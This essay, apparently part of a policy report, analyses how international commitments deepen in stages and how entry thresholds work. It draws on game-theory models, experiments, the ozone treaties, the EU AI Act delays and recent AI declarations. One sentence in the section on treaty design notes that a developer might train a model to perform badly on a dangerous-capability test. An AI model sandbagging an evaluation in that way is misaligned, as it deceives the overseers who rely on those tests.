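The compliance condition described earlier assumes that a state can punish cheating by going back to its old behaviour, but some concessions cannot be undone. A government that has shown a rival where its data centres are cannot take that information back. If the rival then cheats, the government can only withhold further concessions, so it needs to have some left to make. Thomas Schelling may have been the first to make this point, in 1960, and Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, worked out how fast two parties can move under this constraint.

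Suppose two states can each reveal any share of their data centres, from 0 to 1. A state that reveals all of them permanently loses 1 a year, and the other state gains 2 a year. A benefit next year is worth 0.8 of the same benefit now. If both reveal everything, each gains a net 1 a year. But if they agree to reveal everything on one day, a state that reveals nothing while the other complies gets 2 a year forever, and the other can do nothing about it. So neither state will go first or trust the other to reveal at the same time.

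Lockwood and Thomas's formula gives the fastest schedule that both states would keep.

| Year | Share revealed so far | New step | Saved by skipping the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.234 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.146 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.092 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 0.057 | 0.29 |

A state that skips the first step saves 0.375 a year for ever, which is worth 0.375/(1 − 0.8), or about 1.88, today. The other state then reveals nothing more, so the cheating state loses the net gain from the later steps, which is also worth about 1.88. It therefore has no reason to cheat. The gain and loss from cheating are equal in every row. A faster schedule would make cheating worthwhile. If each step covered half of the remaining distance, skipping the first one would save 2.5 and forfeit only about 1.67.

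In general, if full openness harms a state by *c* a year and benefits the other by *b*, and next year's benefits are worth a fraction *d* of this year's, the share revealed after *t* steps is 1 − [*c*/(*d* × *b*)]ᵗ. The formula works only when *d* is greater than *c*/*b*, here 0.5. Otherwise no schedule holds, however small its first step. Above that level, less patient governments can still deepen a commitment, but much more slowly. With a *d* of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the first step shrinks to about 0.17, and the states need thirteen steps instead of five to pass 90 per cent.

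### Why the process slows or stops near the end

The steps shrink because states take each one to preserve future cooperation, and there is less of that left to preserve after every step. The states in the example get ever closer to full openness without reaching it. They could not agree on a final step to full openness, because no state has a reason to take a step that everybody knows is the last when refusing would not put any later cooperation at risk. The step before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier step.

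The process stops earlier when each further step costs more than the last. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a state's benefit equals the other's level of cooperation, and its cost is half the square of its own level. The best common level is 1. With a *d* of 0.8, the states begin at 0.4, reach 0.5 in the second period and about 0.69 in the tenth, and never pass 0.8. Near the best level, a further concession costs the giver almost as much as it benefits the receiver. Future steps therefore offer little gain, while a state that skips the present one still saves its full cost.

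In the model, each state gains 0.48 a year at a cooperation level of 0.8, compared with 0.5 at full cooperation, so a negotiator should not concede much for the last fifth. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because the model treats every unit of openness as alike, whereas a government will probably reveal its most sensitive sites last, and those may be the ones that matter.

Lockwood and Thomas found that states can move to full cooperation at once if they are patient enough and can reverse even a little of it, because each can then punish the other by retreating. A negotiator should therefore sort AI concessions by whether a state can undo them. Rented computing and a regular exchange of test results can start at full strength. Disclosures of site locations and chip designs cannot be undone, so they need to be scheduled in stages. It may be best to match each disclosure with a service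 that the other side can switch off.

### Shared projects and concessions that help the other side

Some commitments are contributions to one project, such as a joint laboratory for testing inspection equipment. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied partners who take turns paying towards a project and cannot recover what they have paid. They showed that such partners may never finish a project that is worth more than it costs. Suppose the laboratory costs 10 and is worth 7 to each of two states. Neither would build it alone, so in their model neither pays anything. The outcome becomes efficient if the partners make pledges that fall due only once they cover the whole cost. Each state could promise 5, pay only once the other had promised 5, and end up 2 better off. A conditional commitment can therefore replace a series of steps when the goal is a single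 project with a known cost.

Bargaining itself can also be gradual. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) models talks that either party can break off, in which each concession improves what the other party would get by doing so. Suppose two sides are dividing 10. If the talks fail, a mediator gives each side whatever the other has already offered, plus half of what remains after a loss of 2. With no offers, each side would get 4 if the talks failed. If A opens by offering 6, B can break off and collect 7, leaving A with 1. If A opens by offering 1, B would get only 4.5 by breaking off, so it still prefers an equal split. A will therefore concede in small amounts, even if it would gladly accept 5 at the end. A government that sees tiny concessions should not assume that the other side has little more to give.

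### An experiment on raising the stakes

A commitment can also fail when nobody wants to cheat, because each party doubts that the others will do their part. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested whether raising the stakes slowly overcomes this doubt. The experiment, run at Renmin University in Beijing in 2010, put 256 people, mostly students, in 64 groups of four. Each group stayed together for twelve rounds, and its members could not communicate.

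In each round, every participant received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed stake into a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake. With a stake of 14, a contributor finished the round with either 34 points or 6, while someone who held back always finished with 20. Participants learned only whether all four had contributed.

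All groups faced a stake of 14 in rounds 7 to 12. They differed in how they got there.

| Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Groups | Groups that succeeded in round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 18 | 16.7% |
| 14 throughout, with a larger fee for turning up | 10 | 30% |
| 2 throughout, then a jump to 14 | 18 | 33.3% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 18 | 66.7% |

The gap persisted, and in the twelfth round 61.1 per cent of the gradual groups succeeded, against 33.3 per cent of the groups that had jumped and 16.7 per cent of those that had started high. The larger fee tested whether people were simply bolder after earning more in the early rounds, and this did not explain the difference. The evidence that starting low and rising slowly works better than starting high is statistically strong. The advantage over a sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06 over the last six rounds), which is unsurprising with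 18 groups on each side.

A group succeeded only if all four members paid, so small doubts had large effects. More than 90 per cent of participants paid when the first stake was 2, and about 60 per cent when it was 14. If four people decide independently, those rates give success in roughly 66 and 13 per cent of groups. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of people paying fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40. Fewer than one in five groups that failed in one round succeeded in the next.

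For treaties, the most important limit of the experiment is that nobody could gain by cheating. A participant who held back while the other three contributed earned 20 points instead of 34. The experiment fits a rule that every government wants to follow as long as the others do, such as prompt reporting of runaway systems. It fits a limit on training much less well, because a state might prefer to be the only one that ignores it. Ye and colleagues discuss other experiments with less favourable results. In one by Andreoni and Samuelson, pairs played two rounds in which each player could gain by cheating. Putting the larger stakes in the second round worked best, but cooperation in that round was still low.

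The participants also saw only the current stake, so the prospect of later steps cannot explain why they paid. Ye and colleagues think that each success made people more confident in their partners. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, by contrast, states know each other's intentions perfectly and cooperate to keep the schedule going. A treaty with a published schedule could benefit from both effects. The confidence may not transfer to new partners, though. When Ye and colleagues reshuffled the groups, people from the gradual ones were 12 percentage points more likely to pay in the next round, but the difference disappeared one round later.

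### Ozone: steps that grew

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985 and opened the Montreal Protocol for signature on 16 September 1987, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987). The convention committed them to research and the exchange of information but limited no chemical. The protocol froze the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels from 1989, and required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. In London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

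Under the protocol, as published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO 1990), the 50 per cent cut applies "unless the Parties decide otherwise". That decision required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, who also had to represent two-thirds of consumption, so any group with more than a third of the votes or of consumption could keep the cut. This rule let a few committed states block the removal of an obligation, whereas the usual treaty procedure lets a few reluctant states block a new one, at least for themselves.

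The protocol could also be tightened quickly. Expert panels had to review the science and the available substitutes in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The parties could then vote to adjust the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the result bound all of them without new ratification. Adding a chemical took a formal amendment that each state had to ratify. The adjustments made in London took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992, and the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that 65 parties had ratified the amendment by July 1993. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* also changed the majority needed for an adjustment. It removed the requirement that the majority represent at least half of consumption, which had favoured large users, and instead required majorities among both poorer and richer countries.

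Two other provisions gave members something to lose. From 1990, parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the protocol. The London meeting set up a fund that paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes, in addition to the ten-year grace period they already had. Members could withhold both market access and money from a country that stopped cooperating, and both remained valuable after the final cut. That may be why the parties could agree on a last step, even though in theory cooperation breaks down when the parties know which step is last.

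The steps also grew, whereas in the theory they shrink. The theory holds costs and benefits fixed, but here both changed. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna conference and later tied it to CFCs. Producers found substitutes sooner than most people had expected, and those that had invested in them had a commercial reason to want the old products banned. In the data-centre example, cutting the cost of openness from 1 to 0.5 would let the next step cover 69 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 37.5 per cent. Lockwood and Thomas mention similar accounts of tariff cuts, in which a first cut moves workers out of the protected industry and weakens the case for raising the tariff again.

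Ozone was an easier problem than AI because a handful of companies made most of the CFCs, the damage was measurable, and no government believed that CFCs would decide the balance of power. Nobody can say how much of the success came from the protocol's design and how much from the substitutes for CFCs. But the design let governments act quickly on good news, since they needed only a vote to bring a phase-out date forward.

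### The AI Act: steps that slipped

The EU's AI Act also came in stages, but here a legislature was tightening duties on companies, so the sequence depended on legislators sticking to it. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which affect people's safety or rights in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, were to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them six days before the first fell due. The table's dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

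| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Documentation by developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
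| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay was that the supporting work was late. Companies were waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and some governments had not set up supervisory authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same report mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and complaints from Washington. Late preparation and outside pressure probably both contributed. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*,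 thought the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet. The first official standard appeared only in October, which supports him.

The law delayed some rules but tightened others. Besides adding the new ban, negotiators restored a duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk category, and they gave companies three months instead of six to mark generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. If she is right, the same objections will return as December 2027 approaches, because the delay did not settle them.

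The delay will also have lasting effects, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules for it take effect falls under the Act only if its makers significantly change the design afterwards. Systems for public authorities have separate rules. A hiring tool sold in October 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but may now escape the duties for as long as its design stays much the same. The delay exempts another sixteen months of sales on these terms.

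Companies also learned that paying to comply by the summer of 2026 gave them no advantage over rivals that had waited. Legal 500 advises against counting on another extension, since legislators chose fixed dates and did not tie them to the publication of standards. But if many companies wait anyway, legislators will again face an unprepared industry a few weeks before the deadline.

### Design choices that make steps add up

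The ozone parties needed a large majority to stop a cut that was already in the text. Such a default can matter more than the size of the steps. Suppose a treaty has four annual steps. If each step needs fresh agreement, and the parties have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing each year, the chance of taking all four on time is about 13 per cent. If each step happens unless the parties agree to stop it, and there is a 10 per cent chance a year that they do, the chance is about 66 per cent. The United States and China could agree that each step goes ahead unless both object. The register might start with sites of more than 100,000 top-end chips and halve the threshold every year, reaching about 1,600 after six years.

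If commitments deepen on an automatic schedule, a government that expects to be bound by the later steps will bargain hard over them before signing, or insist on an easy way out. The Montreal Protocol allowed a party to leave after four years, on a year's notice. Such an exit is better than no treaty, and the notice gives other parties time to react, but in AI a year may be long enough for the departing state to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

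Governments regulating AI would also need reviews that start when capabilities change. Four years between reviews was tolerable for refrigerants but would be far too long for AI. A review could start, for example, when a model trained below the register's threshold shows dangerous ability on an agreed test, and the parties would then have to meet within, say, sixty days. The test result should only start the review, leaving the stricter duty to a vote or a default, because tests are often ambiguous and an unnecessary ban could wreck the treaty, while an unnecessary review would waste a few weeks. The treaty also needs reviews on fixed dates, in case a party delays the test or a developer trains its model to do badly on it.

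Requiring a vote to weaken a rule helps but is not enough. The European Parliament and the member states voted on the postponement in a rush, just before the old deadline. A treaty could require a larger majority to loosen a step than to tighten one, and could bar votes on loosening in the last six months before the step takes effect. It could also limit relief to specific uses or countries. The ozone parties' rules for halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, required a 50 per cent cut from 1995, according to a treaty compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, but let the parties permit production for essential uses. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the CFC phase-out, the other parties gave it a supervised plan and help with funding, and kept the date for everyone else. The EU, by contrast, moved the date for every listed high-risk use at once. It could have exempted only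 the uses that still lacked a standard and ended each exemption when the standard appeared.

### How a stalled sequence shows itself

The earliest sign that a step will miss its date is usually a gap in the preparatory work. Standards, inspectors' budgets and agreed definitions have to exist long before a step can take effect, so a missing one is visible a year or more ahead. For the AI Act, if the remaining standards and national authorities are not in place in the first half of 2027, the December 2027 date is in doubt, even if officials say otherwise.

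When a sequence is stalling, the parties also stop arguing about how strict the next step should be and start arguing about its date, promising with each extension that the substance is unchanged. Reviews may still take place on time but leave the agreed number where it was, even though the evidence has changed. A slowdown is harder to interpret, because the theory predicts that steps will shrink as the parties approach the most they can sustain. But if a year passes without any step while most of the distance remains, at least one party no longer expects the remaining steps to happen.

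A stalled AI rule weakens over time, because a register with a fixed threshold would miss a larger number of dangerous systems each year as algorithms improve. The parties should track the share of the most capable models that the rule still covers. If that share falls for two reviews in a row, the commitment is loosening.

Waiting is risky after the first missed step. The groups in Beijing that failed once seldom recovered, although, unlike governments, they could not talk to each other. The experiment did not test whether a failed group could rebuild by returning to a small stake. The theory gives some reason to try this, since small expected future benefits are enough to sustain a small step, provided both sides still expect more steps to follow.

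## Choosing who signs first and how many must sign

A schedule of steps can make a rule more demanding for states that have already joined it. Negotiators must also decide which states should sign first and how many must ratify before the rule binds any of them. Three obvious starting points for AI are the United States and China, a group of states that want strong rules, and every state at once.

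The United States and China train most of the strongest models, so a rule between them would cover most of what other countries fear, and only two governments would have to agree. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a partial precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts, and other states then bargained over the text. But that treaty mostly restrained other states, while a rule on frontier AI would mostly restrain the two governments that wrote it.

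If every state has to consent, the rule can be no stronger than the least willing state will accept. A smaller group of willing states could agree on a much stronger rule, but it would cover fewer dangerous systems.

In a model by Stone and his co-authors, the size of the leading state affects which of these groups forms. A large leader builds a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leader builds a broad one whose members contribute little. If the same holds for AI, the United States would tend to form a demanding agreement with a few close allies when it had a long lead, and settle for a broad, shallow one when it was losing that lead. However, the model has only one leader, while AI has two that distrust each other.

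### Whom to approach first

Sebenius has also written about the order in which a negotiator should approach possible partners. He advises working out who defers to whom, then planning backwards from the party whose agreement matters most.

Suppose a treaty needs both A and B. A has a 50 per cent chance of signing if asked first, and 60 per cent if B has already signed. B has a 20 per cent chance if asked first, and 80 per cent if A has already signed. Asking A first gives a 40 per cent chance of getting both, while asking B first gives 12 per cent. A third state, C, might sign immediately, but starting with C would halve the chance of a deal if B regards C as its rival's client and C's signature cuts B's chance from 80 to 40 per cent.

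President George H. W. Bush used sequencing to build support for the 1991 Gulf War. He won the UN Security Council's approval for the use of force in November 1990 and asked Congress only in January, when a refusal would have meant deserting a coalition that other governments had already joined. The Senate agreed by 52 votes to 47, a margin small enough that the order may have decided the vote, though this can't be tested.

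In AI, governments probably defer more to key suppliers than to countries with high diplomatic rank. The Netherlands controls the supply of chip-printing machines, South Korea makes much of the specialised memory those chips need, and Japan makes other essential equipment. An agreement among those three on the safeguards they expect from buyers would get attention in Washington and Beijing. But it would be hard to reach, because all three rely on American protection and two of them sell heavily to China.

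### Clubs that start deep and admit members later

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, explained why states that want a strong organisation might admit members one after another, in an order based on how much cooperation each wants. They claim that organisations that start small tend to end up with deeper cooperation than those that start with many members. Gilligan (2004) illustrates the reasoning with the Treaty of Rome, which six countries signed in 1957 to found what became the European Union. If they had included states that wanted less integration, those states would never have agreed to a treaty that went so far.

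A small example shows how the order of signing can matter. Seven states are discussing an inspection rule with a strength from 0 to 10, and their preferred strengths are 10, 9, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each state loses one unit for every point between the actual rule and its preferred one, and having no treaty counts as a rule of 0. A state will therefore accept any rule up to twice as strong as the one it prefers.

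If all seven states must consent, the treaty's strength can't exceed 4, because the state that wants 2 would refuse anything higher. If the three keenest states start alone, they can set the strength at 9, and the state that wants 5 would then join on those terms. The remaining three would lose 1, 3 and 5 units by joining, so the founders would have to offer them something in return, such as rented computing power, or wait for them to change their minds.

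New members also get a vote. If a simple majority of the seven could change the rule, the latecomers would pull it down to 5, the strength the middle state wants. If loosening the rule required six of the seven votes, it would stay at 9, because the two strictest founders would vote against the change. A founding group should therefore settle the voting rules before it admits anyone. The European Union protects its founders' work differently, by making candidates adopt its whole existing body of law before they join.

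The trade-off between how much a treaty requires and how many countries join is weaker when members can have different duties. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

The example leaves out the biggest difficulty for AI, which is that the states wanting the weakest rules may train most of the strongest models. Suppose the states that want 3 and 4 train nine-tenths of them. A rule of 9 among the other willing states then covers only a tenth of those models, while a universal rule of 4 covers them all. The argument for a deep club is sound when every member's restraint counts about equally, or when the club can make outsiders want to join. It is weak when the members have no strong models to restrain and nothing to offer outsiders.

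### What happens when groups grow slowly

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether people can build a large cooperating group by starting with a small one. In each round, every player picked a number from 1 to 7, standing for effort. Players earned more the higher the group's lowest number was, and less the further their own number was above it. If everyone chose 7, each earned 90 cents, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. Choosing 1 always earned 30 cents.

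In earlier experiments with this kind of game, smaller groups did much better than larger ones. By the fifth round, 86 per cent of the 37 pairs had reached the top outcome, compared with 18 per cent of the 27 groups of three. All the groups of eight or more fell to the lowest outcome.

Weber ran five sessions with twelve players from the start and twelve sessions that grew from two players to twelve, nearly always by one player at a time on a schedule everyone knew. In nine of the growing sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round. In the other three, they had waited in another room and knew nothing about those rounds. The table gives the results from each group's fourth round with all twelve members.

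| How the group formed | Sessions | Lowest number in each session | Players choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew, and newcomers knew the record | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew, and newcomers knew nothing | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Slow growth worked some of the time, but only when newcomers knew the group's record. Three of the nine informed groups kept to 7 as they grew to twelve members, which no group that started with twelve managed. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they reached twelve. When whole sessions are compared, the differences from the groups that started large are only weakly significant, at about the 10 per cent level. About 70 per cent of the falls in the lowest number came in rounds when someone joined.

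Weber also reports an experiment in which one participant acted as manager and decided when to add people. All four managers expanded too fast, and their groups' lowest number dropped. Two of them started again, expanded more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. Weber suggests waiting for a condition to be met before each expansion instead of following a fixed timetable. A treaty could do this by admitting new members only after every current member has passed a round of inspections.

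Weber's game, like the Beijing experiment on rising stakes, has little bearing on a cap on training because nobody in either could gain by cheating. Weber's players also could not choose who was in their group. When Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave groups and let groups merge, large groups that cooperated fully emerged in most of the communities they studied. Small initial groups set a standard of full cooperation, and people who had doubted at first came to accept it.

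Weber offers no way to move a large group off the minimum once it has settled there. These experiments therefore do not support a plan to sign everybody up to a weak agreement and strengthen it later.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

A state that ratifies a treaty before its rivals may be bound alone. An entry-into-force threshold removes that risk, because the treaty binds no state until enough have ratified it. The threshold also affects which states choose to join.

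In an example with ten states, each member of an agreement loses 4 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives every state, member or not, a benefit of 1. Each member of a group of *k* therefore gains *k* − 4, so four members only break even and five is the smallest group that gains. A state outside the group gains *k* without restraining itself.

| Threshold | Gain to each member if exactly that many join | Gain to each state outside | Chance of reaching it if all ten try |
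|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 99% |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 6 | No state is outside | 60% |

The last column assumes that each state that tries to ratify has a 0.95 probability of succeeding, independently of the others. An attempt can fail because a parliament falls or a legislature runs out of time. With a threshold of ten, every signature is decisive, so no state can free-ride, but a single failure blocks the treaty, and the probability that all ten succeed is only about 0.6 (0.95 to the tenth power). A threshold of eight allows for two failures. If all ten states try, the average gain per state, counting the chance of failure, is about 5.7 with a threshold of eight and 3.6 with a threshold of ten.

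But the states may not all try to ratify. A state that expects eight others to ratify gains 8 by staying out and only 5 by joining as the ninth. If two states stay out for this reason, the other eight must all succeed, which has a 66 per cent chance. The treaty is then barely more likely to take effect than the unanimous one, and its members gain 4 each instead of 6. The average expected gain falls to about 3.2, less than under unanimity.

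A benefit reserved for members can restore the spare capacity. A state that joins gives up 4 and gets 1 back, so if the benefit is worth more than 3, joining is its better choice whatever the others do. The lower threshold is then safe to use.

Real ratifications are not independent. If all ten parliaments were responding to the same alarming accident, the chance that all would ratify could be as high as 95 per cent, and a demanding threshold would barely reduce the treaty's chance of taking effect. Requiring unanimity therefore makes more sense just after a crisis than at other times.

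### Kyoto, the test ban and chemical weapons

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in December 1997, had two conditions for taking effect. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, and the industrial countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The second condition was meant to keep the protocol from taking effect without the large emitters.

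The United States had 36.1 per cent of those emissions. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the remaining 63.9 per cent was enough for the treaty to take effect, but only if Russia, with 17.4 per cent, ratified it. Russia knew this, and at Marrakesh that November the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. Iceland's ratification met the first condition in May 2002, but Russia delayed its own. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said publicly that this would help the protocol. Russia ratified in November, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

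The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators chose their threshold of 55 per cent of emissions fairly well. At 65 per cent the United States could have blocked the treaty alone, and at 45 per cent Russia's signature would have mattered much less. But under any weighted threshold, the last large state needed can demand concessions in return for signing. Russia was in that position even though it gave up little by signing, since its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and its target required almost nothing of it.

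The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses a list instead. The 44 states that must ratify it all had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be about 10 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it would be only 64 per cent. Some of the named states were never close to 95 per cent. India had announced before the text was finished that it would not sign, and it objected to being named in the clause.

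The test-ban treaty's nine missing ratifications weaken the main argument for requiring every state to ratify. A state sees its own ratification as decisive only if it expects all the others to ratify. In the ten-state example, once two states hold out, neither changes anything by ratifying alone, so each can blame the other. The test-ban treaty's ratifiers can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot vote to bring the treaty into force among themselves.

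The 1993 ban on chemical weapons had an easier rule than the test ban and did better. It would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, before either the United States or Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had ratified. States outside the treaty would have no seat on the body that ran the inspections and would face limits on trade in certain chemicals, so American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty. The United States ratified four days before it took effect, and Russia followed that November. Starting without the most important states worked because the treaty put those outside at a disadvantage from the first day, whereas states lost almost nothing by staying out of the test ban.

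### Broad and empty, or narrow and ambitious

International texts on AI show the same trade-off between depth and breadth. The broadest is the New Delhi Declaration, from the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Press counts of its signatories differ because the official total changed as countries joined. IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that India's technology ministry counted 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February, then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala to reach 91. The numbered list that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published with the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names: 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Dawn's figure of 86 countries matches the ministry's first count of 88 if the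 newspaper left out the two organisations.

The United States, China and Russia all signed the guidelines. The Ecuadorian newspaper article *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (Expreso, 2026) offers a simple explanation: the summit ran a day over, the drafters added a clause making the guidelines voluntary and non-binding, and twelve reluctant countries, including the United States, then signed.

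The documents don't support the part about timing. A draft that the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 10 February, more than a week before the summit's last day, already has the voluntary and non-binding language and is nearly identical to the final text. ThePrint's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 20 February that all the major AI countries had already signed. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reports that he also said that day that he was delaying the statement by a day only to get more signatories.

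The voluntary wording may still have mattered. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text, and most of the operative sentences only "take note of" or "recognize" something. But a non-binding text was not enough to persuade the United States and Britain at the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. Both refused to sign that statement, yet both endorsed the Delhi declaration. This time the hosts seem to have removed, well in advance, nearly everything a government could object to. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

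The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding but leaves its parties considerable discretion. Its drafters argued at length over whether it should cover private companies. The European Union wanted it to, while the United States and some others wanted each state to decide. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies, but it may either apply the convention's own obligations to them or take other measures it considers appropriate, and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway's declaration shows how much discretion this leaves, since it names no law.

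The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, because of the concession. It hasn't ratified, and nothing suggests that the present administration wants to. The convention is therefore weaker for all its members because of a state that may never join. The drafters might have done better to offer the leeway for a fixed number of years to any state that ratified, since ratification is what binds a state to a treaty.

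The Council of Europe convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, and none has to come from a state with a leading AI developer. The European Union counts towards the five but isn't a member of the Council, so at least three of the next four must come from members. Two years after the convention opened for signature, it still had only one ratification, which suggests that a lack of urgency in national parliaments can delay even a treaty with a low threshold.

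The September declaration by 22 political leaders, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is narrower and asks for more. Its signatories want tests, incident reports and enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They also raise the possibility of an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The declaration is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it neither sets those thresholds nor creates the institution. Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and neither did the two leading powers.

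| Text | Who has joined | United States | China | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries and two organisations on the official list | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Signed only | No | Protect rights, with a choice of means for private companies, once it is in force |
| Call for Control | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Nothing yet, but its signatories ask for mandatory testing |

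The two lists of supporters give a rough measure of how much support shrinks as the demands grow. Sixteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control had also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so about one in five of the 87 countries on the Delhi list has backed the stronger text. This overstates the drop, because India spent months collecting names for a summit it was hosting, while the appeal launched by the Finnish and Norwegian leaders is still open.

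The Call came three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It cannot have prompted the incident channel that the two presidents then agreed on, because American officials had been pressing for one the previous weekend.

The signatories have more leverage over developers than over Washington. They include the head of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, whose markets the large American companies want. They could require any company selling to their citizens to pass the tests they describe, and recognise one another's results so that a developer would have to pass only once. This mutual recognition would provide the exclusive benefit that the ten-state example requires. Each new country would make a single pass more useful to developers,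 giving them a reason to ask their own governments to join. The arrangement would not cover models that a company uses only internally or that a government trains for itself.

### Treaties that wait for a condition

The term "conditional AI treaty" covers two kinds of proposal. In the audit treaty by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, only an audit that finds danger can trigger a pause. A government that doubts the danger can sign easily, because it expects that the pause will never come. The other kind is conditional on participation, so states sign now but their duties apply only once named rivals have accepted them too.

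In its climate policy, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to 30 per cent. "Comparable" had no agreed meaning, so the EU could always judge that the condition had not been met, and other countries could never be sure what would meet it. A similar promise on AI would need a condition that outsiders can check, such as the United States and China both depositing their ratifications.

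Negotiators don't have to guess the right threshold. Each state could declare the smallest membership at which it would agree to be bound, and the treaty would take effect for the largest group whose members are all satisfied. Suppose ten states declare 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10 and "never". The treaty starts with eight members. A fixed threshold of ten would have failed. A threshold of five would also have failed, because only three states were willing to join so small a group. A state can still declare a higher number than it needs and hope to free-ride on the others, so this approach also works best when membership itself brings benefits.

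A threshold weighted by computing power, on Kyoto's model, is mostly a bad idea for AI. Suppose the United States hosts 75 per cent of the world's AI computing and China 15 per cent. Any threshold above 25 per cent then gives the United States a veto, and any threshold above 85 per cent also gives China one. No threshold can require the large players to join without giving at least one of them the power Russia had in 2004 to block Kyoto's entry into force.

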